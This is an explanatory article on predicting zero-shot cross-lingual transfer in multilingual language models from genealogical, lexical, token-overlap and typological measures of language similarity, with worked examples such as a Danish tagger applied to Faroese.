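# Predicting zero-shot cross-lingual transfer from the similarity of languages

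## What zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is and what there is to predict

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer means training a language model on a task with examples in one language (the source language), then using it for the same task in another (the target language) without training it on any examples of the task in that language. The results vary widely between language pairs. In *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, De Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022) trained models in 65 languages to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and tested each one on 105 languages. When tested on the language they were trained in, the models labeled 94.1% of words correctly on average. Across languages, the average fell to 57.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Researchers have tried to predict how well transfer will work for a given pair from how similar the two languages are.

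Zero-shot transfer is needed because labelled data, meaning text to which people have added the right answers, is scarce. Universal Dependencies, a shared collection of grammatically annotated text, is one of the broadest sources, yet *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) found usable test data there for only 153 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. *Recipe for Zero-shot POS Tagging* (Vandenbulcke, Vermeire and de Lhoneux, 2024) counted 82 languages in the collection with fewer than 23 training sentences. Developers working on such a language have to use training data from another one, by default English, largely because English training sets exist for most tasks. The choice of source can make a large difference. In African languages, Adelani and colleagues measured differences of up to 14 points between sources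 on the task of finding names in text, a result that *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) cites in arguing for choosing the source carefully. Developers could find the best source by testing every candidate, but that requires training one model per source and having a labelled test set in the target language, which may not exist.

### A Danish tagger on Faroese text

Faroese has about 54,000 speakers. Suppose a developer wants a part-of-speech tagger for Faroese (a program that labels each word with its word class) but has labelled sentences only in Danish.

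The developer starts from a multilingual pretrained model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of unlabeled text in many languages, typically by predicting hidden words. All the languages share one set of parameters and one vocabulary of word fragments. For each word in a sentence, the network produces a list of numbers, called a representation, that reflects the word's meaning and role in that sentence.

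The developer then fine-tunes the network by adding a small output layer that turns each representation into a tag and continuing to train the whole network on Danish sentences with the correct tags attached. The Danish collection that Vandenbulcke and colleagues used has about 5,500 sentences. After fine-tuning, the developer runs the tagger on Faroese without further changes. The Danish labels fit Faroese because Universal Dependencies uses the same 17 tags for all languages, and Faroese uses every one of them, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD for Faroese*.

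*Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023) uses English and French to illustrate why zero-shot transfer can work. If the network gives "the dog ran" and its French counterpart nearly the same representations, an output layer that has learned to tag the English sentence as determiner, noun, verb will tag the French one the same way. Transfer from Danish to Faroese depends on the same kind of similarity between representations.

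"Zero-shot" means that the model has seen no examples of the task in the target language, though it may have read plenty of raw text in that language during pretraining. Vandenbulcke and colleagues compare the model to a student who has to take an exam in Afrikaans but may prepare only with Dutch and German. Faroese is a hard case because the big web collections either lack it or file it under the wrong language, as Snæbjarnarson, Simonsen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer to a Low-Resource Language via Close Relatives*. The collections do contain Icelandic, its closest relative.

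Vandenbulcke and colleagues ran the experiment with Danish, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish as source languages, alone and in combination. The models with Icelandic in their training data did consistently better than the rest, including the model trained only on Danish. The highest zero-shot score, 78.2%, came from Icelandic and Danish together. A model fine-tuned on Faroese itself reached 97.3%, and about 40 labelled Faroese sentences were enough to overtake the best zero-shot model. (*BRAGD*, a tagger trained on annotated Faroese with a finer set of labels, reaches 97.5%.) For Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with only 23 training sentences, zero-shot transfer reached 79.7%, compared with 70.7% for training on the language's own data.

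### Models and tasks

Most of the studies used one of two models. mBERT (multilingual BERT) is a 12-layer network from Google, pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa) was pretrained on web text in 100 languages. Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) note in their review, *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, that few people expected these models to transfer as well as they do, because neither was trained on translations or any other signal linking one language to another. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, had already found that mBERT performed strongly on all five tasks they tried.

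Generative models, which write text in reply to a prompt, are now the usual tools. A user can set them a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the source language is the language of the examples. A prompt with four Danish examples and a Faroese question is called "few-shot", but it is zero-shot across languages because none of the examples is in Faroese. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, tested six small generative models in this way and found that expectations from fine-tuning do not consistently hold. A finding about mBERT therefore needs new evidence before anyone applies it to a prompted model.

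Five tasks recur:

- Part-of-speech tagging gives each word its word class. The usual score is accuracy, the share of words with the right tag.
- Dependency parsing finds the word on which each word grammatically depends, and names the relation (subject, object and so on). The labelled attachment score, or LAS, is the share of words for which the parser gets both right.
- Named entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the marked names are correct) and recall (how many of the real names the model marked).
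- Natural language inference takes two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.
- Topic classification assigns a sentence to a subject such as sport or politics.

The datasets for these tasks cover very different numbers of languages, which limits what a correlation can establish. In *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026) used 147 target languages for tagging and parsing, 185 and 762 in two topic classification datasets, and 15 for inference, from the standard dataset, XNLI. They class only one of those 15 as low-resource, so any claim that similarity matters little for inference rests on a narrow sample of mostly large languages.

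### The transfer matrix and three aims of prediction

Testing every source on every target gives a transfer matrix. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, published a small one for part-of-speech tagging with mBERT, here in per cent accuracy:

| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on German | Tested on Spanish | Tested on Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
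| English | 96.8 | 89.4 | 85.9 | 91.6 |
| German | 84.0 | 94.0 | 86.3 | 88.4 |
| Spanish | 81.6 | 88.9 | 96.7 | 93.7 |
| Italian | 86.8 | 87.8 | 91.3 | 98.1 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the scores within one language, and the other twelve cells hold the transfer scores. Some papers, including de Vries and colleagues', put the sources in the columns instead. Four European languages are a mild example. Elsewhere in the same study, a tagger trained on Urdu tagged 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, although the two languages use different scripts, while one trained on English tagged 49.4% of Japanese words correctly.

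Papers use the phrase "predicting transfer" for three different jobs, and often slide from one to another.

Explaining the scores means working out how much of their variation is associated with language family, with word order, and with the model's pretraining text. De Vries and colleagues did this with a regression. The factors they had measured accounted for 47.1% of the variance in their matrix. Adding a separate adjustment for each language and each target family raised the figure to 91.1%.

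Forecasting means predicting the score for a language pair that nobody has tested. For example, predicting whether the Danish tagger will reach 75% or 50% on Faroese helps decide whether to use it or pay someone to annotate 40 sentences. The 91.1% is of limited use for this, because the adjustment for a new target language is unknown until somebody has tested a model on that language.

Ranking means ordering the candidate sources for one target. Ng and colleagues frame source selection this way, as a question of which source to try first. The order of the scores within one column of the table above matters, mostly at the top, but their absolute values do not.

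A measure can be good for one of these jobs and poor for another. An example is the crudest measure available, whether two languages belong to the same branch of Indo-European. English and German are Germanic, and Spanish and Italian are Romance. A developer who always picks a source from the target's own branch gets the best available source for German, Spanish and Italian, but loses 2.8 points for English, where German gives 84.0 and Italian gives 86.8. The measure therefore ranks sources respectably, though random picks would be right for at least three of the four targets about one time in nine. It is close to useless for forecasting scores, because pairs from the same branch score between 84.0 and 93.7 and pairs from different branches score between 81.6 and 91.6.

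Conversely, a predictor can forecast scores fairly well without helping to rank sources. Every transfer score on Italian in the table is higher than every transfer score on English, so knowing the target alone gives a fair forecast. But it doesn't help rank the candidate sources, since the target is the same for all of them. The same is true of any quantity that belongs to the target alone, such as the amount of text in that language in the model's pretraining data.

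### Correlation

Most studies report how well a measure works as a correlation coefficient, and two are in common use. Pearson correlation shows how closely the points lie to a straight line when similarity runs along one axis and transfer score along the other. It goes from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). With *x* for the similarity of each pair, *y* for its score, and bars for averages:

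r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The square of *r* is the share of the variance in scores that the line accounts for. Scoring each of the twelve transfer pairs above as 1 for the same branch and 0 for different branches gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.36 with accuracy, so this measure accounts for about 13% of the variance in accuracy. Choosing a source by the same measure gave the right one three times out of four.

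Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of the raw numbers, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. Suppose some measure puts the similarity of Italian to Spanish at 0.9, to English at 0.3 and to German at 0.2. The scores on Italian run in the same order (93.7, 91.6, 88.4), so Spearman correlation is a perfect 1. Pearson correlation is 0.87, because English is close to German in similarity but closer to Spanish in score. *RunyaNER* (2026) compares several similarity measures with entity recognition scores in Runyankore, a Bantu language of Uganda, across 20 source languages. With a single target language, Spearman correlation comes close to testing how well a measure ranks the source languages.

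Both coefficients also rise when a measure correctly identifies bad sources, but a developer only wants the best one. Blaschke and colleagues trained a simple topic classifier on counts of short character sequences, with no multilingual pretraining, and compared sources separately for each target. Two measures had the same average Pearson correlation with the results, 0.49: character overlap (how many characters the two datasets have in common) and lexical similarity (how alike the two languages' words are in standard lists). They then picked the most similar source by each measure and compared its score with that of the best source. The sources picked by character overlap scored 13 points below the best on average, and those picked by lexical similarity scored 9 points below. Their explanation is that languages with few characters in common nearly always transfer badly to each other, which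 is enough to produce a decent correlation, but a high overlap doesn't guarantee good transfer. Two languages in the Latin alphabet share most of their letters even if they share no words. The correlations alone don't show the 4-point difference between the two measures. That difference is an average, though, and the losses vary too widely between targets for it to be a good guide to any one language.

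### Three families of measures

Many papers call the similarity measures proxies because they stand in for a transfer test. The measures fall into three kinds. Genealogical similarity is closeness in the family tree of languages. Danish, Faroese and Icelandic are all North Germanic, but Icelandic is closer to Faroese than Danish is. Lexical similarity is how alike the two languages' words are, which researchers measure from standard word lists. A related measure, overlap, counts the words, word fragments or characters that two actual texts share. Typological similarity is likeness of structure, such as word order or the inventory of sounds, regardless of ancestry. Many researchers measure it with URIEL, a database of language features and distances, which they access through the software lang2vec. Six of the thirteen studies of linguistic similarity that Philippy, Guo and Haddadan tabulated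 in 2023 used it.

Some studies also use geographic distance, and others compare the model's internal representations of the languages. No measure has predicted transfer reliably in every setting. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) calls linguistic proximity an inconsistent predictor because its effect varies by task and because transfer can be competitive between languages that share neither a script nor a family. Part of the inconsistency may come from the measures, since two papers that both report "language similarity" can have computed quite different things.

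## Measuring relatedness, distance on the map and shared vocabulary

Related languages inherit words and grammar from a common ancestor, so a relative of the target language is a natural first choice of source. *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes choosing a relative as common practice, but notes that languages in the same family don't always have the same properties. Researchers have to express relatedness as a number to compare it with transfer scores.

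### Scores from a family tree

The usual tree comes from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages that divides each family into branches and sub-branches. Blaschke and colleagues follow the path from the root of the family to each language, and score a pair of languages by the share of nodes their paths have in common. The paths below come from a simplified tree with fewer levels than Glottolog's.

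| Language | Path from the root |
|---|---|
| Faroese | Indo-European → Germanic → North Germanic → West Scandinavian → Faroese |
| Icelandic | Indo-European → Germanic → North Germanic → West Scandinavian → Icelandic |
| Danish | Indo-European → Germanic → North Germanic → East Scandinavian → Danish |
| Hindi | Indo-European → Indo-Iranian → Indo-Aryan → Hindi |
| Finnish | Uralic → Finnic → Finnish |

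The paths for Faroese and Icelandic share four of their six distinct nodes, so the pair scores 4/6, or 0.67. Faroese and Danish share three of seven (0.43). Faroese and Hindi share only the root, one node of eight (0.13). Faroese and Finnish share none and score 0. By this measure, Icelandic ranks ahead of Danish for a Faroese tagger, which agrees with the experiment by Vandenbulcke and colleagues.

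A "share of nodes" can be computed in more than one way. Dividing by the average length of the two paths gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.22 and 0 for the same four pairs. This keeps the order but changes the scale, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

A harder problem is that the number of levels between root and language varies from tree to tree, because some families are larger or more fully documented than others. For this reason, Blaschke and colleagues warn that the scores are only a rough measure of relatedness. If linguists agreed on two further levels between Germanic and North Germanic, Faroese and Icelandic would have six nodes in common out of eight, and their score would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 although the languages had not changed. Conversely, two languages that make up a family by themselves, both attached directly to the root, have one node in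 common out of three. They score 0.33, below Faroese and Danish, even if their speakers understand each other easily.

Ranking the sources for a single target reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If two candidates split from the target at the same node, the one with more levels below the split still gets the lower score. The tree can't rank sources for a target with no known relatives, such as Basque, because every candidate scores 0. Glottolog puts constructed languages under one heading, which would make Esperanto and Klingon relatives, so Blaschke and colleagues skip that top level.

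### Distance on the map

URIEL's geographic distance, which Lin and colleagues use, is the shortest distance over the earth's surface between the two languages' locations, divided by the greatest distance possible, about 20,000 km. Tórshavn, the Faroese capital, is about 800 km from Reykjavík and 1,300 km from Copenhagen, so Faroese is roughly 0.04 from Icelandic and 0.07 from Danish.

Distance on the map might help predict transfer because neighbouring languages borrow words, and sometimes grammar, from each other, whether or not they are related. Finnish scores 0 with Swedish on the family tree but has borrowed a great many Swedish words. However, neighbouring languages are often related, so part of the apparent effect of distance may come from shared ancestry. A single point on the map also poorly represents a language that has spread overseas. Afrikaans descends from Dutch, but Cape Town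 and Amsterdam are some 9,600 km apart, a distance of 0.48.

### Lexical similarity from word lists

A more direct approach is to compare the words themselves. The Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP) has collected short lists of basic vocabulary, typically 40 meanings such as "water", "fish" and "tongue", for thousands of languages. The words are written in a simplified phonetic alphabet, so they can be compared even between languages with different scripts.

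The standard comparison is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other. Long words leave room for more edits than short ones, so the normalised version, LDN, divides by the length of the longer word. Here are three of the ASJP meanings in Faroese and Danish, in ordinary spelling to keep them readable:

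| Meaning | Faroese | Danish | Edits | LDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | vatn | vand | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| fish | fiskur | fisk | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| tongue | tunga | tunge | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

The average is 0.344. Icelandic spells all three words exactly as Faroese does, so its distance from Faroese on this tiny list is 0.

Some likeness is pure chance. Two languages that both have short words and few sounds will produce accidental matches even if they have no connection. LDND corrects for this by dividing the average LDN of words with the same meaning by the average LDN of words with different meanings:

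LDND = average LDN (same meaning) / average LDN (different meanings)

The Faroese and Danish words above make six mismatched pairs, such as *vatn* with *fisk*. Five of them have an LDN of 1. The sixth, *tunga* with *vand*, has an LDN of 0.80 because both words have an *n* in third place. The average is 0.967, so LDND is 0.344/0.967 = 0.356.

The correction is small here because Faroese and Danish words seldom match by accident. If two unrelated languages have so few sounds that words with different meanings differ by only 0.80 on average, words with the same meaning will also differ by about 0.80. This would look like a slight resemblance on LDN alone. LDND divides 0.80 by 0.80 to get 1, which means no resemblance beyond chance.

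Edit distance has another weakness, which LDND inherits. Replacing *t* with *d* costs as much as replacing *t* with *m*, although related languages often have *t* in one and *d* in the other. The linguist Gerhard Jäger worked out a score that takes such patterns into account. For each pair of sounds *a* and *b*, it compares how often they stand opposite each other in words that are probably related, p(a,b), with how often chance alone would pair them, given their overall frequencies q(a) and q(b):

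score(a,b) = log [ p(a,b) / (q(a) · q(b)) ]

Two sounds that correspond more often than expected by chance get a positive score, so a *t* matched with a *d* can increase similarity. Blaschke and colleagues calculate lexical similarity as 1 minus Jäger's dissimilarity, and average the results when ASJP has several word lists for one language.

Across the languages studied, lexical similarity and the tree score have a correlation of 0.87. This is expected, because the lists consist of basic words. Languages borrow these less readily than other words, so a resemblance between two lists mostly reflects common ancestry. A study that puts both measures into one regression will have trouble separating their effects. For choosing a source language, lexical similarity has the advantage that it rarely produces ties.

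The terminology in this area is loose. In their 2023 review, Philippy and colleagues treat LDND as a measure of lexical overlap and write as if a common writing system increased that overlap. Sharing a script can't increase the overlap measured on ASJP lists, because ASJP transcribes every language into the same alphabet.

### Overlap between two texts

To measure overlap, a researcher takes a text in each language, lists the distinct items in each (called types, and counted once however often they occur), and counts how many types appear in both lists. With *A* and *B* for the two sets of types, Lin and colleagues define overlap as

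o = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The denominator counts the shared types twice, so two identical texts score 0.5, the maximum. A reader who takes 0.4 for a modest overlap has misread it badly. The more common Jaccard overlap counts each shared type only once in the denominator:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = o / (1 − o)

It runs from 0 to 1. J rises whenever o rises, so the two always rank language pairs in the same order. Their correlations with transfer scores can still differ slightly if a study uses Pearson's coefficient.

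In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) split English and Spanish web text with XLM-R's tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model reads. The English text contained 78,469 types and the Spanish 78,381, with 73,455 in common. So o = 73,455/156,850 = 0.468, close to its maximum, and J = 0.88.

In the same study, English and Chinese had a Jaccard overlap of 0.68, which seems surprisingly high for two languages with different scripts. In *Language Transfer for Early Warning of Epidemics from Social Media* (2019), by contrast, English and Japanese training data had no tokens in common, and Chinese and Japanese, which both use Chinese characters, shared 21% of their vocabulary. Much of the gap probably comes from the texts. Kallini and colleagues trained each model on 6.6 billion tokens of web text, and many English words appear at least once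 in that much Chinese text. These words raise the overlap even if they are rare, because a count of types gives a word that occurs once the same weight as a word that occurs a million times.

It helps to weight the overlap by how often each shared type occurs. The shared types make up 99% of the running Spanish text, 71% of the Chinese and 61% of the Arabic. This reverses the order of Chinese and Arabic, since Arabic has a slightly higher type overlap with English (0.70 against 0.68). Wu and Dredze used both counts in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, measuring only how much of the target language's test set also occurs in the English training data. For Indo-European languages, the overlap was usually below 50% of types but between 50% and 75% of running text, because shared fragments tend to be frequent.

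### Words, fragments and scripts

Measured overlap depends as much on the size of the unit as on the formula. The Jaccard overlaps below are for single words, and "trigrams" refers to sequences of three characters.

| Pair | Whole words | Trigrams | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese *fiskur*, Danish *fisk* ("fish") | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Serbian вода, Croatian *voda* ("water") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
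| The same pair, both in Latin letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hindi *kitab*, Urdu *ktab* ("book"), both in Latin letters | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Whole-word overlap doesn't reflect the similarity between *fiskur* and *fisk*, because a grammatical ending makes them different words. Trigram overlap does, because the two words share a stem. Character overlap does too, but it has the drawback already described for languages that share an alphabet.

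With subword tokens, the measured overlap depends on the tokenizer. If it splits Faroese *fiskur* into *fisk* and *ur*, the word shares one of its two tokens with Danish *fisk*, but if it keeps *fiskur* whole, the two words share none. Tokenizers tend to split text in languages with little training data into very short pieces, and Kallini and colleagues cite several studies in which this inflated the overlap.

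A difference in script removes nearly all shared vocabulary. Serbian and Croatian have the same word for water, but its Cyrillic and Latin spellings share no characters, because even the letters о and а, which look the same in both alphabets, have different computer codes. The overlap between real texts in different scripts is mostly numerals, punctuation, web addresses and foreign words. Some tokenizers also produce meaningless matches. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, so a token can contain only part of a character. Two unrelated characters can then share a token simply because their codes contain the same byte.

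Transliteration, which converts one script into another, restores all of the lost overlap for Serbian but only some of it for Hindi and Urdu. Urdu spelling normally leaves out short vowels, so a letter-by-letter conversion gives *ktab* where Hindi gives *kitab*. Blaschke and colleagues converted their whole topic classification dataset into Latin letters without accents and retrained the simple classifier that counts short character sequences. Average accuracy across languages rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%. Most pairs of languages in the dataset share few words in any script, so transliteration had little to restore.

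A pretrained model has learned each language in a particular script, so changing the script can lower accuracy even when it gives two languages more characters in common. Pires and colleagues trained an mBERT tagger on ordinary Hindi and English and tested it on text that mixes the two. It labelled 86.6% of words correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari, its normal script, but 50.4% when the Hindi was in Latin letters, a script in which mBERT had not learned Hindi. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, concludes that converting text to another script often helps but can make performance worse.

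The crudest measure is whether the two languages use the same script. It can rule out some source languages, but it can't distinguish among the hundreds written in the Latin alphabet. Script still matters in current models. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports 13% lower accuracy when a question and the knowledge needed to answer it come from languages with different scripts, partly because the models fail to match names across scripts. That study tested factual recall, though, and the drop in accuracy for a tagger or parser could be quite different.

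### Whether shared tokens cause transfer

Languages that share many words are usually also related or spoken near each other, and have similar grammar. A correlation between vocabulary overlap and transfer therefore doesn't show that the overlap itself improves transfer.

Shared vocabulary could plausibly help transfer because a model stores one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If both Danish and Faroese text contain the token *fisk*, the model uses the same embedding for both, and training on either language adjusts it. Pires and colleagues suggested that tokens found in all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, act as anchors. Because these tokens have to fit into a single space of representations, the words around them would be mapped into that space too.

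The first evidence, from 2019, was mixed. Pires and colleagues plotted the entity recognition scores of 16 languages against the Jaccard overlap of the word pieces in the names. The scores of an English-only BERT model depended directly on overlap and fell almost to zero between languages with different scripts. mBERT's scores barely changed with overlap, and were between 40% and 70% even for pairs with almost none. However, Wu and Dredze found in *Beto, Bentz, Becas* that overlap with English had a correlation above 0.5 with mBERT's transfer scores on four of five tasks, all except natural language inference. They suggested overlap as a simple guide to choosing a source language, though English was the only source they had tested.

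Both studies compared languages as they naturally occur. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, changed the overlap and kept everything else the same. They created "Fake English" by shifting the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake English keeps the grammar, word order and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language. They then pretrained small two-language BERT models, some on real English and a second language, others on Fake English and the same second language, and tested natural language inference in the second language. Removing all overlap lowered scores by 1.4 points for Spanish (72.3% to 70.9%), 0.7 for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi. Entity recognition got worse only for Russian. Scrambling the word order during pretraining had a much larger effect, lowering the Hindi inference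 score from 59.6% to 43.1%.

*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reaches a milder conclusion from a similar experiment. In one condition, the researchers removed shared tokens, or anchors, by attaching a language label to every word. In another, they added anchors by swapping in words from a bilingual dictionary. More anchors helped, especially for less closely related language pairs. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), a thesis with a similar comparison, emphasizes instead that transfer still worked without anchors and that earlier work had overestimated their contribution.

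For some years the prevailing view was that vocabulary overlap played a minor part in transfer, and this view influenced tokenizer design. Chung and colleagues in 2020 and Liang and colleagues in 2023 designed tokenizers that de-emphasize overlap between dissimilar languages, and both cited the Fake English result.

Philippy and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile the findings, based on an experiment by Deshpande and colleagues (2022) with artificial variants of English. In that experiment, overlap mattered most when source and target had different word orders. English, Spanish and Russian have broadly similar word order, so removing the overlap between them would do little harm. Hindi word order does differ from that of English, but the two languages overlap so little that there was hardly anything to remove. This explanation fits the results available in 2023 but fits the next set of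 results poorly.

Kallini and colleagues pretrained 24 two-language models, each about the size of the original small GPT-2, on English plus one of six other languages. A model looks up each token's embedding by the token's number. To separate English from Spanish, for example, the researchers added a large constant to the token numbers in the Spanish text, so that *actor* in Spanish had a different embedding from *actor* in English. They did not change the text, how words were split into tokens, or how often each token appeared.

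They compared four conditions. In the first, the languages kept all their shared tokens, and in the last they kept none. In between, they kept either the tokens whose meanings are most alike in the two languages or an equal number of those whose meanings are least alike, judging meaning by how XLM-R represents each token in context. After fine-tuning on English inference data, the models achieved the following accuracy in the other language, where guessing gives about 33%:

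| Target | All shared tokens | Similar meanings only | Dissimilar meanings only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost disappeared. Accuracy in English hardly changed, so the models had learned the task but failed to transfer it. In Spanish question answering, F1 also fell, from 52.8 to 7.5. Even sharing tokens with unrelated meanings, the "false friends" of the title, led to much better transfer than sharing none.

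These results contradict the Fake English ones. On the same inference dataset, removing overlap between English and Spanish lowered the score by 1.4 points in 2019 and 32 points in 2025, and similar word order did not prevent the larger drop. K and colleagues used BERT, which fills in hidden words by reading the text on both sides, and trained it for 2 million steps. Kallini and colleagues used models that predict the next word from left to right, and trained them for 100,000 much larger steps. Nobody has shown which difference is responsible, and Kallini and colleagues leave longer training and other model sizes to later work. The newer result is probably the better guide to today's generative models, which also predict the next word, though they are much larger.

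*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, October 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of test. The researchers examined whether a model can carry a grammatical rule from one language to another. The rule is that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun, so in "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with *dogs* and not with *donkey*. They trained small models on a first language whose text either did or did not contain sentences that reveal this rule, and then on English text with all such sentences removed. If the models that had seen such sentences in the first language did better on English agreement, they must have learned the rule from that language.

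The most telling case used English as both languages, so the grammar was identical and only the token numbers could differ. Evidence in the first stage raised accuracy in the second by 5.5 points when the full vocabulary was shared, 0.8 points when the token numbers were separate, and 5.8 points when just 1,000 tokens were shared. German showed the same pattern with smaller gains (1.7, 0.8 and 2.7 points), while Japanese showed no reliable gain in any condition. On a second benchmark, built from naturally occurring sentences, only the English-to-English gain was reliable. In the Fake English study, by contrast, a model trained on the task in Fake English did almost as well on real English (77.5%) as on Fake English (78.0%). One likely reason is that K and colleagues' model read both versions during the same pretraining, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on one language after the other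 and froze the main layers before the second. They caution that their finding may not extend to ordinary multilingual pretraining.

*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) also used a cloned copy of English, but trained the model on the original and the clone together. A small number of shared tokens was again enough to improve the model markedly.

So a few shared tokens can help transfer a great deal, and additional ones much less. If that holds generally, overlap can cause transfer and still predict it weakly, because almost any two real languages in a large web corpus already share so many tokens that more overlap helps little. English and Chinese shared 57,102 token types in Kallini and colleagues' data. Across their six languages, with all shared tokens in place, the Spearman correlation between Jaccard overlap with English and inference accuracy is only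 0.49. Turkish has more overlap with English than Chinese does (0.77 against 0.68) but scores 14 points lower. Six languages are too few to give a precise correlation, but this one is much weaker than the effect of removing overlap altogether would suggest. Diminishing returns from overlap would also explain the nearly flat line that Pires and colleagues found for mBERT.

*One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) describes models pretrained on romanised or phonetic text instead of normal spelling. The improvements did not correspond to the change in vocabulary overlap. English and Spanish share less vocabulary in phonetic script, since words like *animal* are spelled the same but sound different, yet transfer between them held up. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) tries to separate the effects of shared characters, tokens and sounds, which transliteration usually changes all at once.

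Which tokens two languages share also seems to matter more than how many they share. In the Arabic models of Kallini and colleagues, the shared tokens with similar meanings were often English words that appear in Arabic text. These tokens made up about 10% of the Arabic text, and sharing only them gave an accuracy of 61.1%, practically the same as with all the shared tokens. Sharing an equal number of tokens with dissimilar meanings gave 49.4%. Jaccard overlap is 0.08 in both of these conditions and 0.70 in the condition with all shared tokens. Someone relying on overlap alone would therefore miss the 12-point difference between the first two conditions and expect a large difference between sharing only similar-meaning tokens and sharing all of them, where there is almost none. One remedy is to weight each shared token by how similar its meaning is in the two languages. Hämmerl and colleagues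 (2025) found that overlap weighted in this way does correlate with transfer across different scripts, but computing it requires a model or aligned translations, not just a word list or a tokenizer.

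## Measuring similarity of grammar and sounds from typological databases

Two languages can have similar structures without sharing ancestors or vocabulary. Turkish and Japanese both put the verb at the end of the sentence and relative clauses before the noun, but linguists have not established that they are related, so their similarity based on the family tree is 0. A parser trained on Turkish might still do better on Japanese because it has learned to expect the verb at the end. Typological similarity measures this kind of likeness. Researchers calculate it from databases in which linguists have recorded the properties of each language, mostly from published grammars.

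### WALS, Grambank and PHOIBLE

WALS Online (2013), edited by Matthew Dryer and Martin Haspelmath, is the web edition of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. Each WALS feature is a question with a short list of possible answers. One feature is whether the subject normally comes before or after the verb. Grammaticon's *Order of subject and verb* gives English and Turkish as examples of languages where it comes before, and Welsh as an example where it comes after. Another feature is the usual order of subject, object and verb, and the possible answers are the six orders and "no dominant order". A third is whether the language has a passive.

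WALS Online's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* explains that some languages hardly ever depart from a single order, while others allow all six. Both kinds get the same code if their usual order is the same, so one code can cover quite different languages.

*Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Dolicki and Spanakis, 2021) counts 192 features and 2,662 languages in WALS. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) reports that over 80% of the values are missing. The problem is worse for comparisons, because a feature can be compared only if it has a value for both languages. The counts in WALS Online's *Combination Order of Subject, Object and Verb / Passive Constructions* add up to only 323 languages with values for both features.

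Grambank is newer and fuller, covering 195 grammatical features, such as whether a language puts articles before the noun, for 2,467 languages, with only 24% of the values missing. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how far ancestry constrains grammar. Grambank's compilers chose the features so that the value of one almost never logically determines the value of another, but the features are still correlated in practice. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* tested 191 proposed universals (rules such as "languages with this word order also have that one") on Grambank and found support for about a third, mostly rules about word order and hierarchies. Two languages that agree on one word-order feature are therefore likely to agree on several.

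PHOIBLE (2019) is a collection of sound inventories, which list the distinct sounds each language uses. It contains 3,020 inventories covering 2,186 languages and 3,183 different sounds. Some languages have several inventories because linguists disagreed about which sounds those languages use.

Differences in notation also make it hard to compare sounds across languages. *DistaLs* (van der Goot, Ploeger et al., 2025) is a toolkit that calculates many kinds of language distance, including the share of PHOIBLE sounds that two languages do not have in common. This distance is 0.81 for Western Frisian and Danish and 0.82 for Dutch and Mandarin, which can't be a fair comparison. Part of the reason is probably that the Danish inventory includes a *b* marked as voiceless, which another linguist might have written as *p*. A comparison of exact symbols treats the two as unrelated sounds.

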